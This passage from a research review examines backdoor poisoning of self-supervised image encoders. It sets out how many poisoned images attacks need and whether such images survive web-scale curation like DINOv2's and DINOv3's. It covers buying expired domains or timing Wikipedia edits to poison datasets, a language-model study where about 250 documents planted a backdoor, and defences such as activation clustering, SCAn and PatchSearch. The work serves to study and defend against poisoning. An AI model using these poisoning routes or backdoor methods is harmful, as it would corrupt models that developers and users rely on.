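CorruptEncoder and BLTO both did far better in their designers' own tests than in those by Chen and colleagues. For BLTO, a lower poisoning rate and a smaller network may explain part of the drop. CorruptEncoder had the same poisoning rate, network and pre-training method in both studies, and Chen and colleagues used its official reference images and the improved version. Yet its success rate with MoCo v2 was 55.1% in their tests, compared with 96.2% in the original study. Researchers know their own attack best and can tune it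 to their set-up. This may also favour Noisy Alignment, which Chen and colleagues designed.

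## Getting enough poisoned images into a web-scale collection

In experiments on these attacks, researchers put the poisoned images directly into a finished dataset, usually at a rate of 0.5% or 1%. An attacker on the open web can only publish images and hope that a crawler collects them. The images then have to pass the developer's filters and selection rules, and enough of them have to reach training to have an effect.

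Saha and colleagues had in mind the simple pipeline behind SEER, a 2021 encoder trained on a billion random public Instagram images. They were sure that nobody had inspected the images, because doing so would cost about as much as labelling them. SEER's developers did not curate the collection, so a stamped photograph that got into it would probably have reached training. More recent pipelines discard most of what they collect.

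### From a public page to a training batch

Researchers at Meta describe two such pipelines. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, reduced 1.2 billion web images to 142 million. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reduced 17 billion Instagram images to 1.689 billion and added smaller datasets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a simpler version of the DINOv2 pipeline, which selects about 143 million of 2 billion images and adds about 17 million from existing datasets. All three pipelines keep about one web image in ten.

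DINOv2's raw images came from links in a public repository of crawled web pages, and DINOv3's came from public Instagram posts. Anyone can post images on the web or Instagram, but an attacker cannot tell whether a crawler will collect them. Saha and colleagues note that several attackers could coordinate to release more poisoned images.

Content filters are unlikely to remove many poisoned images. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues discarded links from unsafe or restricted domains, removed pornographic and similar images, and blurred recognisable faces. DINOv3's images had already passed Instagram's moderation, which is meant to keep out harmful content. A picture of a dog with a coloured square on it would not break these rules, and a faint pattern is even harder to notice.

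Duplicate removal could matter more, depending on how the attacker makes the images. Oquab and colleagues used copy-detection software to remove near-duplicates from the web images. Stamped versions of 650 previously unpublished photographs should stay in the collection, because they resemble each other only in the patch. If the attacker stamps photographs that are already online, the software may match a stamped picture to its original and keep only one of them. CorruptEncoder's images may be more likely to be removed, since the attacker makes all 650 from three cut-out objects. Oquab and colleagues also removed near-duplicates of their benchmarks' test images, the source of the cut-out objects in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

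The next step selects web images that resemble trusted ones. Oquab and colleagues used an existing encoder to compute a representation of every image, then compared the web images with curated datasets such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks. For each image in a large curated dataset, they took the four most similar web images. For small datasets, they sampled from the group of web images that each curated image belonged to.

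A stamped Rottweiler has a reasonable chance of getting in. The patch lowered the accuracy of clean MoCo v2 encoders by only about three points, so a clean encoder usually still recognises the dog. But the stamped picture competes with every other Rottweiler on the web for a few places, and even a small shift in its representation could put it behind them. ImageNet's 1,300 or so training photographs of Rottweilers would bring in at most 5,200 web images. This limits the number of clean web Rottweilers as well as poisoned ones, so 650 stamped pictures, if they got in, would make up an eighth of those 5,200.

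DINOv3 combines this kind of retrieval with balancing. Siméoni and colleagues sorted the 17 billion images into 200 million clusters averaging 85 images each, grouped these into larger clusters over four more levels, and sampled from the hierarchy so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. Balancing would thin out stamped Rottweilers if they were clustered with ordinary ones, but if the patch gathered them in clusters of their own, it might treat them as a rare subject and keep a larger proportion of them. Zhou and colleagues remark that most studies of poisoning contain little about how poisoned images change clusters, and their own experiments concern clustering models, not the curation of training data.

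These comparisons also depend on the choice of encoder. DINOv3 and *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* both used DINOv2 encoders. There is no sign that these have a backdoor, but a backdoored encoder would place images with the trigger close to the target class, so more of them could be selected for the next training set.

Finally, the software shrinks and crops the images. DINOv3 trained mostly on square crops of 256 and 112 pixels. A patch that covers 5% of a photograph still covers 5% after shrinking. Fine patterns like CTRL's are more fragile because shrinking affects them much as blurring does, and CTRL works poorly on blurred images.

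These are inferences from how each step works, since the attack experiments skipped all the steps before cropping. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that automated curation relies on unvetted outside data, and propose a detector for poisoned images. They tested it on photographs with small, calculated changes that make a classifier fail, but no backdoor trigger, so the results do not show whether images stamped with a trigger would survive selection.

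Developers have reasons other than security to curate their data. In a shortened training run, Siméoni and colleagues' full data mixture reached 87.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the raw pool. The gap was much larger on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, where the mixture reached 87.0% and the raw pool 70.1%. However, Siméoni and colleagues mention that Fan and colleagues scaled up to models of 7 billion parameters in 2025 without curating their data.

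### Changing datasets that other people download

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied a more reliable way to poison a dataset, which is to buy expired domains that its images are downloaded from. Publishers often release a large image dataset as a list of web addresses, and each user then downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired. Whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it, even if the picture was harmless when the publisher listed it.

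"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. The paper's table of individual datasets gives slightly lower minimums. The image counts below are the dataset sizes multiplied by these minimum shares.

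| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 2,600 |
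| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | 610 |

An attacker with $1,000 could have poisoned 650 images, the number used in the standard patch attack, in every dataset in the table except FaceScrub, where the minimum is just under 650. But FaceScrub is the only dataset where the attacker could have matched the standard attack's poisoning rate of 0.5%. Whether the attack is practical at this scale therefore depends on whether it needs a certain number of poisoned images or a certain share of the dataset.

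Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire. Carlini and colleagues also bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

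Most of these datasets pair images with captions, and the rest pair them with names. A developer who trains without labels can use the images and ignore the text. DINOv2's software also downloaded images from links recorded in an earlier crawl, so an image could change between the crawl and the download. Expired domains would not help an attacker poison DINOv3's training data, because its images came from Instagram posts.

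Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed that they publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, including LAION-400M, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. The most widely used download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the purchased domains, can now check them. Three datasets released after the study first came out still lacked hashes.

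Checking hashes can reject harmless images, because websites often re-encode or resize their pictures. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which have probably changed for harmless reasons. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of them, but attackers can make altered pictures that fool it.

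Hashes also don't protect against a picture that was poisoned before the publisher listed it. Saha and colleagues' attacker publishes stamped images from the start, so those images would match their hashes. Carlini and colleagues concede that general web crawls have no trusted original to compare against. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but leave the details to future work.

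They also checked whether someone had already used expired domains in this way, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among the CC-3M domains hosting more than ten images, they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, and in 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. Their search could not have found images that someone had poisoned before the datasets were made.

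A second attack in the same study targets Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when Wikipedia will save a copy of an article can make a malicious edit shortly beforehand, and the copy will keep that edit even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, though they expect limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. The attack is mainly a concern for text, but some of the image datasets also include many pictures from Wikipedia.

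### How many poisoned images it takes

The patch attack weakens quickly as the poisoning rate falls. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 1,683 false positives at 1% and 461 at 0.5%. At 0.05%, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline with CTRL, whose success rate for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% at a poisoning rate of 1% to close to 50% at 0.5% and about 24% at 0.1%.

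If the share is what matters, these rates imply enormous numbers of images for a large collection:

| Collection | Images | 0.05% of the collection | 0.5% of the collection | 650 images as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | About 130,000 | 65 | 650 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 640 | 6,400 | 0.05% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 71,000 | 710,000 | 0.0005% |
| SEER | 1 billion | 500,000 | 5 million | 0.00007% |
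| DINOv3, balanced part | 1,689 million | 845,000 | 8.4 million | 0.00004% |

Five million stamped photographs of Rottweilers would be hard to produce and harder to hide, but a few hundred might be enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the collection. Saha and colleagues suggest this possibility, reasoning that a larger collection contains more images of each class, but they did not test it.

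The experiments on ImageNet-100 cannot show whether the number of poisoned images matters or their share of the dataset, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together. The proportion of the target class that carried the patch also rose, from half of the Rottweilers at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to all of them at 1%.

No outsider could do this on the web. Suppose one in 10,000 pictures in a collection of a billion shows a Rottweiler. The collection then has 100,000 Rottweilers, and adding 650 stamped ones would put the patch on only 0.6% of the class. The attacker would have to add 100,000 stamped pictures to put the patch on half the class. An attacker could get closer to half by choosing a subject that hardly anyone photographs. Tejankar and colleagues added pictures of a dish that ImageNet-100 does not include and stamped all of them. The attack succeeded 62.5% of the time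 on average, one of the best results for a patch.

Comparing experiments on different datasets gives some idea of which quantity matters. The next table lists all three quantities for MoCo v2 with the patch attack and SimCLR with CTRL. The numbers of images are calculated from the rates and dataset sizes.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Success rate |
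|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ImageNet-100 | 65 | 0.05% | 5% | Near the clean level |
| Patch | ImageNet-100 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 9.3% |
| Patch | ImageNet-100 | 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 34.0% |
| Patch | ImageNet | 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 2.0% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | About 24% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.5% | 5% | Close to 50% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 12% |
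| CTRL | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 100% | 68.8% |

In two of their patch experiments, Saha and colleagues stamped the patch on every image in a class of about 1,300. The success rate was 34.0% on ImageNet-100 and 2.0% on the full ImageNet, where these images made up a tenth as much of the data. Some of the gap arises because ImageNet has ten times as many classes, and some false positives went to other breeds of dog. Comparing the results with those from clean encoders partly allows for this, and shows that poisoning multiplied the false positives by 73 on ImageNet-100 and by 19 on ImageNet. The same number of poisoned images thus seems to have been less effective in the larger collection, but the ImageNet encoder was also less accurate, and the result comes from a single target class.

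The proportion of the target class that is poisoned may be less important. CTRL used the same number of poisoned images and the same poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the poisoned images made up ten times as much of the target class on CIFAR-100. The attack did not work better there. At the lower rate, its success rate was 14 points above chance on CIFAR-10 and 11 points above on CIFAR-100, where chance is 10% and 1% respectively. At the higher rate, the figures were 75 and 68 points. Saha and colleagues' experiment with ten kinds of cat suggests the same for patches, because it produced many false positives with only a tenth of each class stamped. But the ten classes resemble one another, which may have reinforced the effect, and there is no count from a clean encoder to compare with.

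So it may not have been necessary to stamp half of the images in the class, as the original experiments did. An attacker would still need to poison enough images overall, and the comparison between ImageNet-100 and ImageNet gives some reason to think that the number needed grows with the size of the collection.

### How often training uses each image

The number of poisoned images is also an incomplete measure, because small experiments use each image many times. Tejankar and colleagues trained BYOL for 200 passes over ImageNet-100, so the encoder processed each of the 650 stamped images 200 times, for a total of 130,000.

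DINOv3's main training phase had one million steps of 4,096 images each, or 4.1 billion images counting repeats. A tenth of the steps used only ImageNet, so each ImageNet picture came up about 320 times. The other 3.7 billion were spread over at least 1.7 billion different images, so an average web picture came up about twice. If influence depends on repetition, a stamped picture on Instagram would have had about a hundredth of the influence on training that it had in the small experiments. The encoder would also have processed ImageNet's clean Rottweiler pictures about 400,000 times in total.

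If each stamped image appears about twice in training, an attacker would need about 60,000 of them in the final training set to match the 130,000 appearances in Tejankar and colleagues' experiment. DINOv3 makes ten crops of an image at each appearance instead of two, so matching the number of crops would take about 12,000 stamped images, still far more than the experiment's 650. These figures are based on averages, and images in the retrieved part of the collection may have appeared more often. It is also unknown whether an encoder learns as much about the trigger from ten appearances of one picture as from ten different pictures.

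The size of the collection may have another effect on methods that use negatives. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 330 of MoCo v2's negatives come from stamped images, so the encoder still has to use the dog to pick out the right partner. With 650 stamped images in a billion, the expected number is 0.04. The patch alone would then nearly always identify the partner, so training would reward the encoder more for detecting the patch but less for connecting it with the dog. In Li and colleagues' experiments with very strong triggers, triggered images drifted away from the target class, perhaps for a similar reason. The same could happen with a rare patch, even if the encoder learned to detect it very well.

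### Evidence from language models and captioned images

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training data comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. The researchers added poisoned documents that teach a model to produce useless output when a trigger appears.

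The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked equally well on all four model sizes with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Each model also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. Unlike the image experiments, this study kept the amount of poison fixed while the clean data grew, so it could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

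Even so, the result may not carry over to unlabelled images. A poisoned document contains both the trigger and the output the attacker wants. Because a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, it is trained directly to produce that output after the trigger, which is close to giving the trigger a label. A photograph of a Rottweiler stamped with the trigger has no such label, and the model links the trigger to the class as a by-product of learning to match views of the same image.

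The text attack also has a different aim, which is to make the model produce useless output. That output does not have to resemble anything else the model has learned, and hardly any clean text will contain the trigger and counteract the poisoning. In the image attack, the encoder has to place triggered images close to a class that it learns mostly from clean images. As the collection grows, the encoder gets better at recognising that class without the patch, which could weaken the link between the patch and the class. However, the attack on BYOL grew stronger early in training, while the encoder was still improving.

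Attacks on models that learn from images and captions also succeed when very little of the data is poisoned. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier attacks often needed to poison only 0.01% of the data, citing Carlini and Terzis, who worked with datasets of 3 million images. At that size, 0.01% is about 300 images.

In a larger test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing any captions, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the label the attacker wanted. Using another 1,000 images, they made an image-safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable in more than 90% of attempts.

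Here too the captions serve as labels, because Carlini and colleagues chose images whose captions already named the class they wanted. Their attack also targeted a single picture known in advance, which is easier than making a trigger work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Still, their test shows that a tiny share of a web-scale image collection can change what a model learns, so the low share of 650 images in a billion does not by itself rule out a backdoor.

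A direct test for unlabelled images would follow the design of the language-model study. Researchers would put the same 650 stamped Rottweilers into collections of 130,000, 1.3 million and 13 million images, keep the proportion of clean Rottweilers the same in each, and train every downstream classifier on the same 100 classes. They would also have to vary the number of passes, to separate the effect of the number of different images from the effect of how many times training uses them. At the speed of Saha and colleagues' MoCo v2 training, with the same number of passes, the middle collection would take about five days on two graphics cards and the largest about 50 days.

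## Why defences that rely on labels fail

Before 2021, researchers had developed many defences against backdoors, mostly for classifiers trained on labelled images. These defences work badly on encoders trained without labels, partly because they rely on labels. Web-scale collections are also too big to check by eye, and some triggers are hard to detect even when every image is labelled correctly.

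### The cost of looking at the images

The simplest defence is for someone to look through the training images. Saha and colleagues consider this impractical for unlabelled data, since it would take about as much work as the labelling that developers want to avoid. At one second per image, checking the billion Instagram pictures used to train SEER would take about 278,000 hours, or some 140 years of full-time work for one person. People who label a dataset by hand have to look at every image and may notice a coloured square, but nobody has to look at the images when the labels come from search terms or captions.

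Inspecting images by hand becomes impractical when the collection is very large. At one image per second, one person could check ImageNet-100's 130,000 images in about 36 hours. If 0.5% of them (650 images) were stamped with a trigger, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five. But if a collection of a billion contained 650 stamped images, a person would have to check about 1.5 million to expect to find one. A person would probably miss a trigger as faint as CTRL's no matter how many images they checked.

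### What three supervised defences compute

Automatic defences remove the need to inspect images by hand, but many process the data one class at a time. An early example is activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It assumes that different features lead a network to label a real speed limit sign and a stop sign stamped with a trigger as "speed limit".

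The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the output of its last hidden layer for each training image. For each class, the software condenses these outputs to a few dimensions and uses K-means to divide them into two clusters. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and clean examples ended up in different clusters more than 99% of the time. K-means always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether the division means anything. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest three tests:

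- Clean classes tend to divide into clusters of similar size, so a small cluster next to a large one is suspicious.
- The silhouette score measures how well the clusters are separated. If $a$ is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. An average above 0.10 to 0.15 for a class suggests poisoning.
- The defender can retrain the classifier without the suspect cluster and then use it to label that cluster. If it labels most of the "speed limit" signs as stop signs, the original labels were probably false.

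The last test works only if the poisoned images have false labels. A retrained classifier would presumably still recognise stamped Rottweilers as Rottweilers, so the poisoned images would pass the test. The size test would also fail on the standard patch attack, because half of the Rottweilers carry the patch and the two clusters would be about equally large. Both problems would remain even if the defender had a correct label for every image.

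Tejankar and colleagues point out that the defender cannot start without labels, because there are no classes to divide. Splitting the whole dataset in two would probably separate something like animals from vehicles.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that activation clustering misses and a defence against it, the statistical contamination analyzer (SCAn). The attacker stamps a trigger on images of one class and gives them a false label, but also stamps it on images of other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network then has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image, which mixes the representations of poisoned images with those of the target class. This mixing can therefore occur in supervised learning as well.

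SCAn treats the representation $r$ of an image from class $t$ as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is what all images of a class share, and the variation $\varepsilon$ covers differences such as lighting and pose. Tang and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class and estimate that distribution from a small clean dataset. A poisoned class should have two identities, $\mu_1$ for its clean images and $\mu_2$ for its poisoned ones. For each class, a likelihood-ratio test compares how well one identity and two identities explain the data. If two identities fit much better, the defence flags the class as poisoned and draws a boundary halfway between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$.

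The boundary works only if the identities are far enough apart. If they are four standard deviations of the variation apart, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side, and at one standard deviation about 31% does. SCAn needs labels both to estimate the identities and to test each class.

Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, examines a finished classifier instead of the training data. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest trigger that makes the classifier assign images of all other classes to $t$. The candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which says how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

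$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Such a change usually has to alter a large part of the image for an ordinary class, but it can be as small as the attacker's trigger for a target class. The defender compares the sizes of the changes across all classes and computes an anomaly index for each class. An index above 2 marks a class whose change is suspiciously small.

Neural Cleanse's search requires output classes and some correctly labelled images. An encoder by itself has no classes, but anyone who builds a classifier on it has both. A lack of classes or labels therefore doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse fails on such classifiers.

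### What happened when researchers tried them

Li and colleagues tested all three defences against CTRL, using encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. They gave activation clustering the class labels that a real defender would lack, but it still missed the target class, which had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. Neural Cleanse failed in every trial, with an average anomaly index of 0.72.

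SCAn estimated identity and variation from 1,000 test images, then analysed 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 28% of the triggered images. It caught 63% when a supervised classifier was backdoored with the same trigger, and 97% when the supervised attack used a patch.

Catching 28% of the poisoned images would do little to stop CTRL. If SCAn caught the same share of the 500 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, 360 would remain, a poisoning rate of about 0.7%. CTRL succeeded close to half the time even at 0.5%.

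Li and several of the same co-authors investigated why defences that rely on labels fail in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They described supervised and self-supervised attacks in one framework, TRL, in which an attacker first chooses which images to alter and then how to apply the trigger. This let them use the same kind of poisoned images with and without labels. In the main comparisons, they altered only images of the target class and left the labels correct, so the supervised versions were clean-label attacks. They poisoned 1% of the training set.

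Besides SCAn and Neural Cleanse, they tested Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and STRIP. ABL sets aside images whose loss falls unusually low early in training. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and flags it as suspicious if the classifier's prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger should dominate whatever it is blended with. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Except for Neural Cleanse, the figures are the share of poisoned or triggered images that the defence caught.

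| Defence | CTRL's pattern, no labels | CTRL's pattern, correct labels | Patch, no labels | Patch, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, 0.5% false alarms | 28.0% | 63.0% | 28.4% | 51.5% |
| SCAn, 2% false alarms | 28.0% | 68.0% | 76.7% | 85.5% |
| ABL, 1% of images set aside | 2.4% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 93.6% |
| STRIP, 1% false alarms | 1.1% | Not reported | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.09 | 4.57 |

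SCAn caught 51.5% of the poisoned images in a supervised patch attack, far fewer than the 97% in the CTRL study, although both attacks used a randomly placed patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The attack in the CTRL study may have used false labels, which would make the poisoned images stand out more. Either way, the contrast between 28% and 97% greatly overstates the effect of removing labels. With a patch and a 2% false-alarm rate, SCAn's detection rate was only nine percentage points lower without labels than with them. With CTRL's pattern, the difference was 40 points.

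### How the backdoor and normal features develop together

The difference is largest for ABL, and the loss curves show why. In the supervised attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than on clean ones, sometimes almost to zero within the first few epochs, because a trigger that always appears with the same label makes that label easy to predict. In self-supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell gradually, at about the same pace as on clean images. Detecting the trigger is not enough to minimise the loss in this setting, because other poisoned images contain it too.

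The loss still contained some information about which images were poisoned. When ABL set aside 5% of the images, it caught 39.6% of those with CTRL's pattern, about eight times as many as random selection would catch. The study attributes the increase over the 1% setting mainly to the low poisoning rate, but that does not explain why ABL did so much better than chance. However, the signal is too weak to be of much use, since ABL had to set aside a fifth of the dataset to catch 63.6% of the poisoned images.

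To see where poisoned images end up after training, the same researchers also looked at the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images in a set with equal numbers of poisoned images and clean images from each class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean target images. In the supervised attacks, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of any unrelated class.

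Measurements of mutual information support the same conclusion. Mutual information here estimates how much of an image's original content survives in its representation after the attacker adds the trigger. In supervised attacks, it dropped quickly to its minimum as the trigger got stronger, and the attacks still succeeded. The self-supervised attacks worked best when some of the original content survived.

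The backdoor also develops alongside ordinary recognition within the network. The researchers cut an encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on each output. Between the shallowest and deepest cuts, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1%, and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. Because the two develop together, the backdoor is difficult to remove without damaging the rest of the encoder.

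Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images, on the assumption that some of them serve only the backdoor. Removing about 240 neurons from the supervised classifier reduced the attack success rate to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the self-supervised encoders, pruning lowered the attack success rate and accuracy together, and stopping the attack required removing almost all the neurons.

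### Which failures missing labels explain

ABL most likely failed because the images had no labels, since the same triggers were easy to find when labels were present. ABL can use any loss, so it does not strictly need labels, but without a label to predict, the encoder no longer learns the trigger faster than everything else.

On average, Neural Cleanse also missed CTRL's pattern in supervised classifiers, with an index of 1.47, so missing labels alone cannot explain its failure on this trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like Neural Cleanse assume a fixed pattern in the image and miss triggers that change images in other ways. CTRL's trigger faintly changes the whole image, so a search that favours small patterns is poorly suited to finding it.

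When the trigger was a patch, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the supervised model but missed the one in the self-supervised model. This may be partly because the self-supervised backdoor was weak. The patch attack succeeded only 33.2% of the time with SimCLR, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on nearly every image.

STRIP fails more because labels are correct than because they are missing. It caught 2.4% of triggered images when the supervised patch attack used correct labels and 30.6% when the attack used false ones. With correct labels, the trigger does not dominate the image when STRIP blends that image with others.

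Activation clustering has trouble in other labelled settings too. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images are hard to separate if the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports tests on classifiers that had acquired backdoors in normal training, without an attacker. Activation clustering rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets that contained triggered images.

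Missing labels also limit the attacker. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, the attacker added the trigger to 200 images of a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and labelled them as the target class. The classifier then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class. When the attacker poisoned 2,000 images from ten classes in the same way, the figure was 95.8%. Someone who poisons unlabelled images cannot use false labels to link the trigger to a class, which helps explain why the early attacks on encoders were weaker than the best supervised ones.

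A supervised defence called decoupling first pre-trains the encoder without labels, so that false labels cannot tie the trigger to the target class. It then trains a classifier and removes images that are classified with low confidence. But attacks like CTRL exploit self-supervised pre-training itself, and the classifier's confidence was about as high on the poisoned images as on clean ones.

Supervised attacks that must keep the labels correct do not always succeed more often than attacks without labels. In the TRL experiments on CIFAR-10, the two clean-label supervised attacks succeeded 66.7% and 31.5% of the time, while CTRL's pattern succeeded between 61.5% and 98.3% of the time without labels, depending on the pre-training method. On ImageNet-100, the supervised attacks succeeded 98.4% and 84.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% to 48.1% for CTRL.

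Although the representations of triggered images lie close to those of the target class, they form a much tighter group than those of any clean class. The TRL paper therefore used DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to search the representations without any labels. On CIFAR-10, DBSCAN caught 96.6% of the images poisoned with CTRL's pattern, but it also removed 10.2% of the clean ones. After the model was retrained on the remaining images, the attack succeeded only 13.3% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and accuracy on clean images was 80.1%.

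The result depends on the settings. When the researchers required a group to have at least 100 images instead of 30, DBSCAN removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 of the 500 poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. OPTICS, a slower algorithm that is less sensitive to such choices, caught 99.6% of the poisoned images without removing any clean ones. It took an hour and a half to process 50,000 small images, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds. Defenders can therefore find poisoned images without labels, at least in a small dataset, but the computing time may become an obstacle in a large one.

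## Finding poisoned images in the training set

A developer who suspects that a training set is poisoned can use the backdoor to find the poisoned images. The developer pre-trains an encoder on the whole set, looks for images that have an unusual effect on it, removes them and pre-trains a second encoder on the rest. Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to counter the patch attack in this way, without labels or images known to be clean. The first encoder is used only to find the poisoned images, so its network and pre-training method can differ from those of the second.

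### How PatchSearch scores an image

A small patch can largely determine the representation an encoder gives an image. PatchSearch looks for small areas with this kind of influence. It computes a representation of every training image and uses K-means to sort the images into 1,000 clusters, which hold about 127 images each on ImageNet-100. The clusters substitute for the missing class labels. Images stamped with the patch should fall into the same few clusters because the encoder gives them similar representations.

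The software then examines individual images with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that contribute most to a classifier's score for a chosen class. An encoder has no classes to score, so Tejankar and colleagues use the image's similarity to the centre of its own cluster instead. The software cuts out the 60 × 60 pixel square with the highest heat-map values and treats it as a candidate trigger.

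To test the candidate, the software pastes it on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the cluster that the candidate came from. Let $c(z)$ be the cluster of a test image $z$, and let $z_t$ be the same image with the candidate pasted on it. The poison score of the examined image $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{number of test images } z \text{ with } c(z) \neq c(x) \text{ and } c(z_t) = c(x)$$

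For example, a poisoned photograph of a tabby cat might be in a cluster with other cat photographs that carry the patch. Grad-CAM highlights the patch, and the software cuts it out with a narrow margin around it. If pasting this cutout onto the 1,000 test images moves 400 of them, including ambulances and geese, into the cat's cluster, the photograph scores 400. In a cat photograph without the patch, Grad-CAM might highlight the face. If pasting the face moves only 15 images, that photograph scores 15.

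The software picks the test images closest to the centres of their clusters, which makes them hard to move to another cluster. They don't all have to be clean. The number needed depends on how strong the backdoor is. With 32 test images, all of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned when the target was the Rottweiler, but only 20% were when it was the ambulance. The ambulance figure rose to 80% with 316 test images and stayed there with 1,000.

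### From twenty suspects to the whole training set

Scoring all 127,000 images would require running the encoder on 127 million altered pictures. PatchSearch avoids most of this work by scoring two random images from each cluster and giving the cluster the higher of the two scores. It discards the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, samples the remaining ones again, and repeats this until no clusters are left. The rounds cover 2,000 images, then 1,500, then 1,125, and so on, so the total approaches 2,000 / (1 − 0.75) = 8,000 images, or about 6% of the training set.

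The search only has to find a few clear examples. PatchSearch takes the candidate triggers from the 20 highest-scoring images and pastes them, at random sizes and positions, on other training images. It then trains a small classifier to tell the images with a pasted trigger from those without. Some of the supposedly clean examples are poisoned, so PatchSearch leaves out the images with the highest poison scores and stops training early. Finally, it runs the classifier on the whole training set and removes every flagged image.

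This last step is necessary because the poison score is too imprecise. For some targets, many clean images ranked among the poisoned ones even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image. A classifier trained on the trigger can recognise it in any image, including one where Grad-CAM picked out the wrong area.

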